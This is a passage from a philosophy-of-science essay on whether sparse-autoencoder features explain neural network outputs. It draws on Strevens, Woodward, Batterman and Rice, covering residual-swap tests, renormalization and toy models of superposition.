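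Under Woodward's definition, the range S includes only changes in detail that are consistent with the fixed values. Shrinkage can leave part of a dictionary feature in e, so an experimenter who swaps e for another residual may weaken a feature that she meant to hold fixed. She can check by running the autoencoder on the altered activation and seeing whether it still produces f.

Unlike the gas's temperature, F is not obviously a smaller description. Temperature is one number that summarizes an enormous number of molecular variables, while the list of strengths is often several times longer than the activation it describes. Sparsity still keeps an explanation of one output short.

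Exact equality is too much to ask of a network whose output probabilities shift a little with every change. A version with a tolerance is

D( P(Y | do(F = f, e = r)), P(Y | do(F = f, e = r′)) ) ≤ ε

for at least a share 1 − δ of the pairs r and r′ that one draws from S. D is the total variation distance, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. If a model gives "oui" a probability of 0.90 with one residual and 0.87 with another, and the difference goes to "yes", then D is 0.03. The range S and the share δ correspond to Woodward's two weaker versions of conditional irrelevance. The tolerance ε corresponds to his remark that scientists sometimes leave out a small influence because including it isn't worth the trouble. He adds that how small the influence is remains a fact about the world.

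### Four tests

Four experiments are relevant to the criterion. The most common is replacement, where the experimenter runs the later layers on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of x and compares the output with the original. This keeps F and sets the residual e to zero. If the outputs match, setting the residual to zero made no difference to the output on the inputs tested.

For resampling, she keeps F from one input, takes e from another, and repeats this with residuals from many other inputs. A pass shows that the output didn't depend on which of those residuals was present. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced the closest published method. A hypothesis about how a network works implies that certain activations could be exchanged for others without affecting behavior, and causal scrubbing tests the hypothesis by making those exchanges. The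 group applied it to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that judges whether parentheses balance. Resampling e is a narrow case of the same idea, in which the hypothesis is that nothing at this location matters except F.

In an interchange test, she replaces the strength of one feature on the base input with its strength on the source input and leaves everything else, including e, unchanged. Suppose the small network has a = 0 and q = 0.3 on the base input and a = 1 on the source. Replacing a gives L = 2.15, so the answer switches from no to yes, as it should if a controls the answer. Passing the test shows that the feature carries the information the explanation attributes to it, and that the base's residual doesn't stop the output from changing. Replacing all of F at once would be less informative. It produces the same activation at that location as giving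 the source input the base's residual, so it repeats the resampling test except for the surrounding tokens.

Interchange tests come from work on causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for explanations that simplify a network faithfully. The experimenter needs an alignment map, which specifies the part of the activation that stands for each variable in the explanation. Researchers have to guess this alignment beforehand and may miss real structure if they guess wrong, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out.

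The last test is to vary a feature's strength by degrees. The experimenter predicts how the output will respond, for example that each extra unit of strength adds a fixed amount to a token's score, and then checks the prediction. If it holds, the test shows over what range of strengths the relationship is invariant. The test can also reveal a dependence on the residual that the other tests miss. In the small network, the answer flips from no to yes when a reaches 0.375 if q is 1, and when a reaches 0.625 if q is −1. So q makes no difference to the answer when a is 0 or 1, but it determines the answer when a is 0.5.

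### Why a faithful reconstruction is weak evidence

Replacement is the easiest of the tests to run, but passing it alone shows the least, because it compares the actual residual with only one other value, zero. Suppose the constant in the small network is −3.9, so that L = 4a + 0.5q − 3.9. With a = 1 and q = 0.3, L is 0.25, and setting q to zero lowers it to 0.1, so the answer is yes both times. But with q = −0.4, L is −0.1 and the answer is no. If every input with a = 1 in the experimenter's sample happens to have q above −0.2, replacement will pass on all of them. She would discover the problem only by substituting a lower value of q from another input.

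A reconstruction can also pass the replacement test without explaining anything. A dictionary with two directions for each number in the activation, one for positive values and one for negative, rebuilds every activation exactly. Replacement therefore never changes the output, but the dictionary only relabels the numbers. Sparsity rules out this extreme case, though a dictionary with many narrow directions may still come close to it. Replacement can't reveal this, because it changes all the features together and doesn't test whether any individual feature has the effect its label describes.

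### What 300 unchanged answers establish

Resampling estimates how often swaps change the answer, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of swaps. Suppose an experimenter makes 300 independent swaps and the answer never changes. If the true rate of changes were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 0.049 for p = 1 percent and smaller for higher rates. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore just under 1 percent. When no answers change, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of swaps, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 swaps.

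The limit applies only to inputs and residuals like those in the sample. Residuals from the same few documents aren't independent, so 300 of them provide less information than 300 from unrelated documents. The rate also doesn't describe the worst case. If one residual in 10,000 would change the answer, 300 random swaps have a 97 percent chance of missing it. A limit of 1 percent may be good enough for someone who wants to know how often a chatbot answers in the wrong language, but not for someone who wants to rule out a rare input on which the residual turns a refusal into compliance. Ruling that out would require searching for the most damaging residual in S instead of sampling at random.

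### Building the criterion into training

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are trained without regard to what the later layers do with e. In 2024 Dan Braun and his colleagues proposed training dictionaries end to end. The network runs on with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and the dictionary is trained to make the final output probabilities match the original ones. This amounts to training on the replacement test. The resulting directions matter to the output, but passing the test is then weaker evidence because the dictionary was trained to pass it. The training also targets only the effect of setting e to zero, not the effect of setting it to other values.

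Newer work in this line looks for the parts of a network in its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, rather than in its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this approach on the grounds that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights. The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that must add up to the original weights, with no residual. Only a few components may be active on any input, and each should be simple. An explanation of a particular output leaves out the inactive components, so the question of conditional irrelevance becomes whether those components could take other values without changing the output.

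That method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with one that uses smaller pieces, each reading from one direction and writing to one direction. A learned function estimates how much each piece matters on each input. During training, the method switches off, by random amounts, the pieces that supposedly don't matter and penalizes any resulting change in the output, so it is closer to resampling than to replacement. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately, avoided shrinking the learned weights, and worked on slightly larger models than the earlier method could handle.

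*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from Goodfire and collaborators, extends the approach to a language model. Its training procedure looks for the combination of pieces whose removal would do the most damage, and requires the decomposition to preserve the network's behavior even then. The paper reports that a small fraction of the pieces accounts for the network's behavior on any given input. Resistance to removals chosen to do damage is a much stronger property than an unchanged answer in 300 random swaps, but a better search might find a damaging removal that the training missed.

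Interchange intervention training, a related technique that Stanford AI Lab describes, changes the network so that it responds to swaps as a chosen explanation predicts. This can make the network easier to explain, but it doesn't explain the network as it was before the change.

### The choice of variables

The tests take the list of features as given, and the most persistent criticism of Woodward's theory concerns this choice of variables. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that because anything with two values counts as a variable, the theory cannot pick out the right level of description. Woodward's definition of proportionality at that time required, in effect, that each value of the cause match a different value of the effect. Franklin-Hall constructs a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks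 at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable meets the requirement, and the theory gives no reason to prefer "red or not red".

Franklin-Hall considers a repair that requires the variable's values to cover every way the effect could come about. This excludes the scarlet-cyan variable. But pigeons may also peck because someone offers them food, tickles their chin or stimulates their cerebellum with an electric current. The best explanation of a peck would then be that the target was red or someone offered food or one of the other things happened, which hardly explains why this pigeon pecked.

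Linear features face both problems. An experimenter who swaps a feature between one pair of inputs has a scarlet-cyan variable, because she knows what happens at only two points. One could also create a lumped variable by defining a "feature" that is present exactly when the activation will lead the network to answer yes. Once an experimenter fixes that variable, nothing else about the activation can change the answer, but the explanation is empty. Conditional irrelevance is therefore not enough to make a feature explanatory.

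Woodward concedes that his earlier definition fails. Under his new one, the better of two claims that use different variables is the one that captures more of what the outcome depends on. The scarlet-cyan claim is worse because it omits maroon and green. He objects to the lumped variable because one can change the target's color without tickling the pigeon, and a blindfold would block the effect of the color but not of the tickling. Color and tickling are separate variables, and an explanation that merges them doesn't cover what would happen if someone interfered with only one.

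Franklin-Hall also argues that lower-level explanations always answer more questions about what would have happened, so Woodward must always prefer them. Woodward replies first that only explanations someone can actually produce should count, and nobody can derive stock prices from particle physics. This reply is weak for neural networks, because anyone with the weights can rerun the whole computation under any change. Millière and Buckner regard a complete mathematical description of a network as useless for explaining what it does in a specific context, but such a description is available. Woodward's second reply applies better to networks. If the details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome, an explanation that includes them answers no further questions about that outcome.

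Woodward's answer to the lumping problem rules out the empty feature, because an experimenter can set a and q separately in the small network, and a variable that means "the answer will be yes" hides this. But he says he has no general account of when one may merge variables, and the days of the week are a hard case. An experimenter can set the strengths along the two directions independently, even to points off the circle, which is a reason to treat them as two variables. Yet the network on its own produces only points on the circle, and for those a single variable, the position, captures everything the two strengths do. The position is therefore enough to explain how the network counts through the week on ordinary text, but predicting how it responds to steering requires both strengths.

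## Batterman and Rice's view: explanation by showing that details do not matter

Strevens's and Woodward's accounts can both explain a single event, such as one broken window or one pigeon's peck. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice are more interested in patterns that recur across physically very different systems. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), they argue that a highly simplified model can explain such a pattern even if it shares few features with the real systems. They think the model is explanatory because of a separate argument that the details distinguishing the systems are irrelevant to the pattern. Their examples come from physics and biology, so applying their view to neural networks again extends it.

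Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, uses rainbows to illustrate the kind of question he has in mind. We might ask why a particular rainbow has the spacing it has, and the answer might cite the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. We might also ask why all rainbows have the same spacing although the drops differ from shower to shower. Batterman thinks that answering the first question for every rainbow there has ever been would still not answer the second.

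### A crude gas that flows like water

The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of water, air and many other fluids without reference to molecules. Batterman and Rice's main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model that produces the same kind of flow from simple rules. Povich (2016) sets out these rules in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. At every tick, each particle on a hexagonal grid moves one step in one of six directions. If particles collide and their momenta add up to zero, as when two meet head-on, their directions turn by 60 degrees.

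Real molecules do not move on a grid, and they attract and repel one another at a distance. But averaged over thousands of particles and steps, the model's flow looks much like a real fluid's. In a pipe, for example, momentum is greatest in the middle and falls off toward the walls along a parabola, as it does when water flows smoothly.

The model and the real fluids do have three things in common. Each particle affects only its neighbors (locality), the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant (conservation), and the fluid has no preferred direction (symmetry). One could say that the model explains because it represents these features correctly. Batterman and Rice call this a common features account, and they put the theories of Strevens and Woodward in the same category. They think it leaves three questions open:

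- Why does the pattern require these common features?
- Why do the remaining differences between the systems not matter to it?
- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

They claim that a mathematical technique called renormalization can answer all three. Renormalization is easiest to follow in the case physicists developed it for.

### How renormalization discards detail

Below a certain temperature, liquid water and water vapor can exist side by side with different densities. As the temperature and pressure rise toward the critical point, at 647 kelvin and 22.9 megapascals, the two densities approach each other, and beyond it there is only one kind of fluid. Carbon dioxide has its critical point at about 304 kelvin and 7.2 megapascals. But near their critical points both fluids follow the same law:

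density difference ∝ ε^β

Here ε measures how far the fluid is from its critical temperature, and β, the critical exponent, is about 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. As magnets warm up, they lose their magnetization in the same way. A standard model of a three-dimensional magnet gives an exponent of 0.315, which Batterman counts as the same value as for the fluids. For a two-dimensional film, the exponent is 1/8. Moving eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore roughly halves the density difference or the magnetization in three dimensions, but lowers the film's magnetization by only about 23 percent.

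Physicists call this sharing of behavior universality. It is hard to derive directly because, near the critical point, droplets of vapor sit inside droplets of liquid, which sit inside larger droplets of vapor, so every scale contributes. Kadanoff reasoned that if the system looks much the same at every scale, one can describe it more and more coarsely without losing the behavior of interest.

To apply the procedure to a magnet, we picture the magnet as a grid of tiny arrows pointing up or down. We divide the grid into blocks of nine arrows and replace each block with one arrow that points the way the majority did. We then shrink the new grid until its arrows are as close together as the old ones were, and work out how strongly the new arrows must influence one another for the large-scale behavior to stay the same. The result is a different magnet with different interaction strengths, and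 we can repeat the procedure on it.

Each round moves the system to a new point in an abstract space of possible systems. The procedure leaves some points, called fixed points, unchanged. All systems that move toward the same fixed point have the same critical exponents and together form a universality class.

Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017) explain in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit* that, near a fixed point, each round multiplies a system's deviation from that point in a given direction by b^y. Here b is the factor by which the scale changes, which is 3 for blocks of three by three, and y depends on the direction. Suppose y is −1 for some detail of the interactions. A deviation of 0.1 in that detail shrinks to 0.1/729, or about 0.0001, after six rounds. If y is +1 for another factor, a deviation of 0.0001 grows to about 0.07 over the same six rounds. Physicists call the shrinking factors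 irrelevant and the growing ones relevant. Distance from the critical temperature is relevant, so an experimenter has to tune the temperature.

Only an infinite system at its critical point reaches the fixed point. Real magnets and fluids are finite, but near their critical points they pass close to the fixed point before moving away, which is enough to give them nearly the same exponents.

The method also shows where universality ends. Batterman describes a dial that gradually changes one system into another, for example by turning nickel into iron or by letting arrows influence their next-nearest neighbors as well as their nearest ones. Turning the dial does not change the exponents. But replacing arrows that can only point up or down with arrows that can point anywhere changes the symmetry, which moves the magnet to another class. Renormalization is much stronger than a resampling test.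 If 300 random swaps change nothing, that is evidence about swaps like those, whereas renormalization explains why a whole family of differences fades and shows which differences do not.

### Do the three questions need answers?

Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, replied to Batterman and Rice in 2015 with three objections. Travis McKenna answers them in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*.

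Lange's most striking objection is that minimal model explanations would run in both directions. If the lattice gas explains the flow of water because both belong to the same universality class, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, but no scientist explains a simple model by citing a messy real system. McKenna replies that the explanation is meant to show why physically different systems all behave the same way, and that the argument putting them in one class does this. The model was never supposed to explain the water. This answers the objection, but on McKenna's reading a minimal model explains nothing without the accompanying argument, so much of the explanation comes from the mathematics rather than from the model, as the phrase "minimal model explanation" seems to imply.

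Lange also objects that heading toward the same fixed point is itself a feature the systems share, which would make Batterman and Rice's theory another common features account. McKenna grants that one may call it a common feature, but denies that it shows how accurately a model must represent a fluid to explain anything, which is what common features accounts use such features to show. This seems right, but it makes the dispute partly about terminology.

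Lange's remaining objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to apply the theory. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if we don't know why the fluid has that symmetry, so it is unclear why an explanation should have to answer the three questions. Povich makes the same point with apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. This explanation works even though there may be no good answer to why apples and bowling balls are both round, and we would need to study the physics of color to say why color makes no difference to rolling. Povich adds that if explanations could cite only things that need no explanation themselves, there would be hardly any explanations.

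He also doubts that renormalization answers the questions. He argues that it shows that the details are irrelevant but not why, and that it cannot explain why water has no preferred direction while some liquid crystals do. To explain that, we have to look at the liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and so favor a direction. His point about liquid crystals is convincing. His point about irrelevant details is less so, because following a deviation as it shrinks from round to round seems to at least begin to explain why it doesn't matter, and Povich himself concedes that the distinction is blurry for the lattice gas.

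Lange and the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger both think that common features are what explain the shared behavior. Batterman replies that someone has to show which common features matter. All the fluids and magnets in the class have the same dimension and symmetry, but they have many other things in common too. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer powerful enough to solve the basic quantum equation for a material and get the right exponent. Fisher thought we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. Similarly, someone who can rerun a network from its weights can reproduce its behavior without understanding why it depends on some details and not others.

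McKenna takes a similar position on the three questions. Without answers to them, the resemblance between the lattice gas and a real fluid could be a coincidence, and an engineer would not know how far to trust it. So Povich's rolling objects arguably do not need the extra argument because everyone already knows that color doesn't affect rolling, whereas nobody knew in advance that the difference between nickel and iron doesn't affect the critical exponent.

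### Does this differ from Strevens's theory?

Saatsi and Reutlinger accept the physics but think that a broadened version of Woodward's theory accounts for it better. They point out that older theories had already predicted universal exponents, but too much universality, since they gave the same exponent whatever the dimension of the system. Physicists still had to explain why the exponents vary with dimension, with symmetry and with the range of the interactions. Renormalization explains this by showing what would happen if one of these were different. For example, a stack of magnetic sheets that do not influence one another behaves as a two-dimensional magnet although it takes up three dimensions. Saatsi and Reutlinger regard the fixed points as only tools for working out these dependencies, because nobody asks what would happen if a fixed point were different.

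Philosophers also dispute whether the dependencies are causal. Reutlinger argues that they are not, partly because the rounds of renormalization are mathematical steps that do not happen one after another in time, as causes and effects do. Sullivan, in *Universality Caused*, replies that no process of abstraction is an event in the system it describes. The formula for a magnet's energy describes how its parts influence one another, and each round produces a coarser description of the same influences. She compares universality with convergent evolution. Golden moles and marsupial moles are not closely related, but they look very alike because they live in similar habitats. An explanation that cites the habitat is causal even though it leaves out the separate history of each species. Sullivan claims only that nobody has ruled out a causal reading of renormalization, and her argument does not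 establish more than that.

If Sullivan is right, Batterman and Rice's theory agrees with Strevens's about any single system. She herself says that the short-range interactions drop out because they make no difference to the large-scale behavior, which is Strevens's condition for dropping them. Strevens would treat the mathematics as a way to find out what makes a difference and the stripped-down causal model as the explanation, whereas Batterman and Rice treat the mathematics itself as the explanation. It is hard to see why this disagreement would matter when the question is about one magnet.

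When an explanation covers several kinds of system, the theories disagree over Strevens's requirement of cohesion. A magnet and a flask of carbon dioxide do not look close together in terms of fundamental physics, so one model that covers both resembles the explanation that a rock or a sonic boom broke the window. Strevens could explain each system separately, but then their shared exponent would look like a coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's remark that such an explanation leaves something out is therefore an objection to Strevens here, although it supported him against Potochnik.

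He might reply that the dial Batterman describes provides the missing cohesion. If we can change nickel gradually into iron while the exponent stays the same, the two metals are ends of one continuous range. This would satisfy a requirement that the systems be connected, though a path through imaginary metals may not be what Strevens means by closeness in fundamental physics. Either way, the argument that the path exists comes from renormalization. Batterman and Rice therefore add something to Strevens's theory when we want to explain a pattern across different systems, and little or nothing otherwise.

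### One network's answer and many networks' features

One might want to explain why a particular neural network gave a particular output, such as a reply in French, or why many networks with different designs, sizes and training data come to represent information as directions that add up. Batterman and Rice's theory suits the second question. In *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, Rice argues that modelers often explain patterns by finding a minimal model in the same universality class as the real systems. A universality class, in his sense, is a set of systems that behave alike despite possibly drastic physical differences. Networks with linear features might form such a class.

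Even if linear features turn up in many networks, that would not show that the residual e can be ignored in any one of them. Whether e made a difference to the French reply depends on what the later layers of that network do with it, which has to be tested by replacement, resampling and the other methods. Nor would it show that linear features are the essential part of a network and the rest is incidental detail, because nonlinear structure can turn up in many networks too. Several language models place the days of the week on a circle, and the same argument would make that circle essential.

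### Toy models of superposition

The best-known candidate for a minimal model of linear features dates from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and his colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. The network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the list of feature strengths, W is a table of weights that compresses it, Wᵀ is the same table used in reverse, and b is a list of constants. ReLU is a simple nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

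Such a network can let two features share one dimension, as in Shi and colleagues' example. If W is (1, −1) and b is zero, the compressed activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's. When the strengths are 0.8 and 0, the activation is 0.8 and the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly. When they are 0 and 0.5, the activation is −0.5 and the network recovers (0, 0.5) exactly. It fails when both features are active. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 give an activation of 0.3, from which it recovers (0.3, 0). But if each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25 percent, so this error is rare.

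Elhage's group found that when features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. As the group made the features sparser, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions and arranged the features' directions in regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

These networks process no text and have almost none of the parts of a language model, which makes them look like the lattice gas. They are quite promising as an explanation of why features overlap, since they identify a factor, sparsity, and show what happens when it changes. But they come with no argument that the details they leave out do not matter. Without one, they explain superposition in language models only if both kinds of network share the relevant properties. Povich and Lange would accept this sort of explanation, but Batterman and Rice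 would call it unfinished.

The toy models do worse at explaining why features are linear. Their inputs are lists of separate features, which they first add up as directions, so the linearity is built in from the start. Batterman makes a parallel complaint about a version of renormalization that Franklin prefers. That version starts from a formula that already ignores most microscopic detail and has the right symmetry built in, so Batterman argues that it assumes the universality it is supposed to explain. The toy models similarly treat their artificial features as independent. The two strengths that fix a day's position on a circle are not independent, so a model that treats them as if they were cannot show whether circles are a detail one may ignore.

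### What could play the part of renormalization

A similar argument about neural networks would need a space of possible networks, a procedure that removes differences between them while preserving the behavior of interest, and a result about where the procedure leads. Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction removes detail, but only at one location in one network. Nobody then readjusts the later layers to keep the behavior the same, whereas a physicist does readjust the interactions between the arrows.

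Training looks more promising, because it moves networks through a space of possible weights, and networks with different starting points might end up with the same kind of structure. But training changes what the network does, whereas renormalization, as Saatsi and Reutlinger stress, changes only the description of a physical system.

Batterman and Rice's second example, from biology, more closely resembles training. Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are rarer, a newborn male has better mating prospects, so parents who tend to produce sons have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until the advantage disappears. The same holds for daughters when females are rarer. Provided sons and daughters take the same parental resources to raise, the population ends up with equal numbers of each, whatever the species or starting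 ratio. Povich notes that Batterman and Rice never specify which mathematical method replaces renormalization in cases like this, but Fisher's argument itself shows why the starting ratio does not affect the result.

A comparable argument about networks would show that, under stated conditions, training pushes any network of a certain broad kind toward linear features. Fisher's argument likewise depends on an assumption about costs. The mathematical results that Lee and colleagues survey are a start, but they do not cover the middle layers, where linear structure is usually clearest.

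Neuroscience has gone further in one case. Some neurons begin to fire very slowly when the current entering them passes a threshold, and fire faster as it increases. They contain different kinds of ion channels, the molecular gates that let charge in and out. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed mathematically that detailed models of many such neurons all reduce, close to the threshold, to one equation:

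dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ + (1 + cos θ)·I

The variable θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, and I is the amount by which the current exceeds the threshold, in suitable units. For a constant positive I, the neuron fires at a rate of √I/π, so quadrupling the excess current doubles the rate, whatever channels the neuron has. In a 2015 paper, *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, the philosopher Lauren Ross argues that this is a minimal model explanation of the kind Batterman describes. Like renormalization for magnets, the reduction starts from the detailed models and shows where their differences disappear. To give the same kind of explanation, interpretability researchers would have to start from networks that differ in detail, derive a shared linear description, and state when the derivation holds.

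Mazviita Chirimuuta's 2014 paper on minimal models and canonical neural computations suggests a less demanding approach. Her main example is normalization, in which a neuron's response equals its own input divided by a sum over many neurons' activity. Different brain areas and species do this through different biological mechanisms. Chirimuuta argues that one can explain why the computation is so common by how it helps handle information, without describing any of the mechanisms. A similar argument might apply to linear features, since each unit in a network begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in one step. This would be a reason for networks to use linear features widely, but they might still use other kinds of features.

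### Do separately trained networks share features?

If the details of a network's training do not matter, networks that differ only in those details should end up with the same features. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and his colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, that differed only in their random starting points. They measured how strongly each neuron responded to tokens in a large body of text and looked for neurons in different versions that responded to the same ones. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had consistent counterparts. However, this comparison covered only single neurons, and two networks could share a direction that does not line up with a neuron in either.

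Researchers who compare directions also face a difficulty because autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same part of a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, varying only their random starting points. With dictionaries of about 131,000 directions, only about 30 percent of the features were shared. Autoencoders trained on two different networks may therefore disagree even if the networks have the same features, so a fair comparison needs the disagreement between two autoencoders trained on one network as its baseline.

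Agreement would also be less informative than it seems. Networks with similar training text, designs and training methods may resemble one another for the same reason as the two kinds of mole, because similar conditions shaped them. Their agreement would then be evidence of common causes. To show that a detail is irrelevant, one has to change it and see the pattern survive. Comparing networks that differ only in their random starting points can't show whether the network's design or training data matters.

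To follow Batterman, researchers would gradually change one such factor, for example the share of code in the training text, and measure how well linear features account for the networks' behavior. An explanation like the one for magnets should also predict where the pattern breaks down. The recurrent network that stores a token's position in nested shells might mark such a boundary, as rod-shaped molecules do for ordinary fluids. For now it is only a counterexample, because we have no theory of which changes in design or training make a network use shells instead of directions.

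## Rice's objection: relevant and irrelevant parts may not separate

Strevens and Woodward both assume that we can sort the factors behind an outcome into those that matter and those that don't. Collin Rice, Batterman's co-author, thinks this often can't be done, and that many good scientific models misrepresent the factors that matter. Applying his argument to neural networks is again an extension. If it applies, a researcher can't defend treating the residual e as zero by saying that the features are accurate and only that assumption is false.

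### Three assumptions

In *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, Rice calls the usual defense of idealization the decompositional strategy and argues that it rests on three assumptions:

- **Target decomposition:** in the real system, the contributions of the relevant factors can be isolated from those of the irrelevant ones.
- **Model decomposition:** in the model, the contributions of the accurate parts can be isolated from those of the inaccurate parts.
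- **Mapping:** the accurate parts of a good model correspond to the relevant factors, and the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant ones.

Rice finds these assumptions in the theories of Strevens, Woodward, Weisberg, and Elgin and Sober. He thinks weaker versions have the same problem. Potochnik, for example, lets an explanation omit minor causes but requires it to account for every significant one. Rice's examples, however, are models that distort significant causes.

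Rice does not dispute target decomposition, because he thinks a theory of modeling shouldn't depend on claims about the ultimate nature of real systems. He uses his cases to argue against the other two assumptions.

### Gases, genes and infinite systems

If a model decomposes, we should be able to remove or correct its false assumptions while its accurate parts still contribute what they did before. Rice thinks the ideal gas law fails this test. The law states that PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, T temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. The theory behind it makes the same false assumptions as the explanation of Boyle's law, and also assumes that the molecules' velocities are statistically independent. This last assumption lets physicists use the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent random quantities approximately follow a bell curve. In real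 gases the molecules interact, and their speeds can differ from the ones the theory gives.

Rice thinks there is no good answer to what the law would look like without these assumptions, because the statistical method would no longer apply. The accurate parts of the model contribute only within a false mathematical framework. He makes the same point about Ronald Fisher's population genetics, whose statistical assumptions came from the theory of gases.

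The mapping assumption can fail even if a model decomposes. The Hardy-Weinberg model describes a gene with two variants. If their frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, then in every later generation 36 percent of individuals have two copies of the first variant, 48 percent have one of each, and 16 percent have two copies of the second. The model assumes an infinite population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration. Rice argues that these false assumptions concern processes that make a difference to how real populations evolve.

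*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* adds a case from physics. In the standard theory, a perfectly sharp transition between liquid and vapor occurs only in a system with infinitely many particles. Rice argues that physicists assume infinitely many particles because renormalization needs them, not to signal that the number of particles is irrelevant. He argues that this assumption distorts the process that produces the transition.

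Rice argues instead that many idealized models are holistic distortions, which misrepresent their entire targets. Such a model can still explain if its outcome depends on certain features in the same way the real outcome does, and he relies on universality to connect the model to its target. He grants that some models decompose into relevant and irrelevant parts.

A similar objection to Strevens comes from quantum chemistry. In 1968 the chemists Roald Hoffmann and Robert Woodward described a rule for certain reactions in which two molecules join into a ring. When heated, the molecules react readily by this route if their pi electrons, a kind of bonding electron, add up to 4k + 2 for some whole number k. Butadiene and ethene react because they have four and two, which makes six, but two molecules of ethene have only four in total and do not. Chemists explain this by the symmetry of the electron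 orbitals. According to the objection, models of this kind explain the reactions correctly even though they distort the causal story. Symmetry would then make a difference to the outcome without being a cause, whereas Strevens looks for difference-makers among the causes.

### A reply on Strevens's behalf

Strevens can't simply accept these cases, because he denies that a model can explain by misrepresenting a difference-maker. His best reply starts from a passage Rice quotes, where Strevens says that the overlap between an idealized model and reality is a set of difference-makers.

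The overlap doesn't have to be a separate piece of the model. The claim that q = 0 in the yes/no network is false, but it implies that q is above −4, which is true and is all the explanation needs to say about q. Real molecules do not have zero volume, but in a thin gas, as in the model, they take up a negligible share of the container. Their velocities aren't perfectly independent, but the correlations may be too weak to affect the pressure noticeably. A physicist may need the exact false assumption to do the calculation even if the explanation needs only the weaker true one.

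The reply to the Hardy-Weinberg case is that the model explains only outcomes that the missing processes didn't alter. In a population of 50, chance typically shifts a frequency of 0.6 by about 0.05 in one generation. In a population of 50,000, the typical shift is about 0.0015. The model can therefore help explain why the frequency hardly moves in the large population, but not why it moved in the small one. A real flask of water undergoes an extremely steep change rather than a perfectly sharp transition, and Strevens could try to explain that change with a series of larger and larger finite systems, as he does for genetic drift.

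The chemistry case is harder. Strevens lets non-causal generalizations help explain regularities, for example the generalization that all normal ravens share whatever physiology makes them black. Orbital symmetry might play a similar role, but it seems to determine which reactions occur as well as describe the molecules that enter them.

This reply answers much of Rice's case against model decomposition, but it requires someone to show that the weaker true statement is sufficient, and sometimes the only known derivation uses the false one. Until someone shows this, the overlap is a conjecture. The reply also relies more on the assumption of target decomposition, because a true statement that covers only the relevant factors must be sufficient for the outcome. Rice set that assumption aside as metaphysics, but researchers can test it in a neural network.

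### What the assumptions mean for an activation

The autoencoder's equation splits an activation into the sum of its features and a residual. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the separate effects of the features and the residual on the output need not sum to their combined effect.

For this equation, target decomposition means that one can isolate the effect of the feature strengths F on the output from the effect of e. In its strictest form, it requires an output score L to be a sum, g(F) + h(e), with no term that depends on both. Model decomposition means that the directions and strengths the autoencoder reports are right even though the claim that e = 0 is wrong. Shrinkage violates this mildly, because it makes the strengths inaccurate. Mapping means that F includes everything that makes a difference to the explanandum and e includes nothing that does.

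The target can decompose even when the mapping fails. In the yes/no network, where L = 4a + 0.5q − 2, the effects of a and q separate perfectly, but the exact value of L depends on both. If that value is the explanandum, the mapping fails.

### When two parts matter only together

Now suppose the network computes L = 4·a·q, where a and q are each −1 or 1, and again answers yes when L is positive. Here a is a linear feature (an autoencoder would need one direction for each sign) and q belongs to the residual.

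| a | q | L | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | no |
| −1 | 1 | −4 | no |
| −1 | −1 | 4 | yes |

If both values of q are equally common, the average of L is 0 whether a is 1 or −1. A researcher who flips a on many inputs and averages the change in L will find no effect, even though each flip changes the answer. Setting q to zero makes L zero on every input, so the network always answers no and is right half the time. Replacing q with its value from a random input changes the answer half the time.

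Strevens's and Woodward's theories both handle this case, because both imply that one may not ignore q. On Strevens's test, neither a = 1 nor q = 1 can drop out of the explanation of a yes. The weaker statement that a and q have the same sign would be enough, but it covers two separate regions, so it probably violates cohesion. On Woodward's definition, a and q are both causes, and a claim that mentions only one of them omits most of the pattern. But the question of how much of L = 4 came from a and how much from q has no answer.

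One can detect this kind of dependence by combining two values of the feature with two values of the residual and computing

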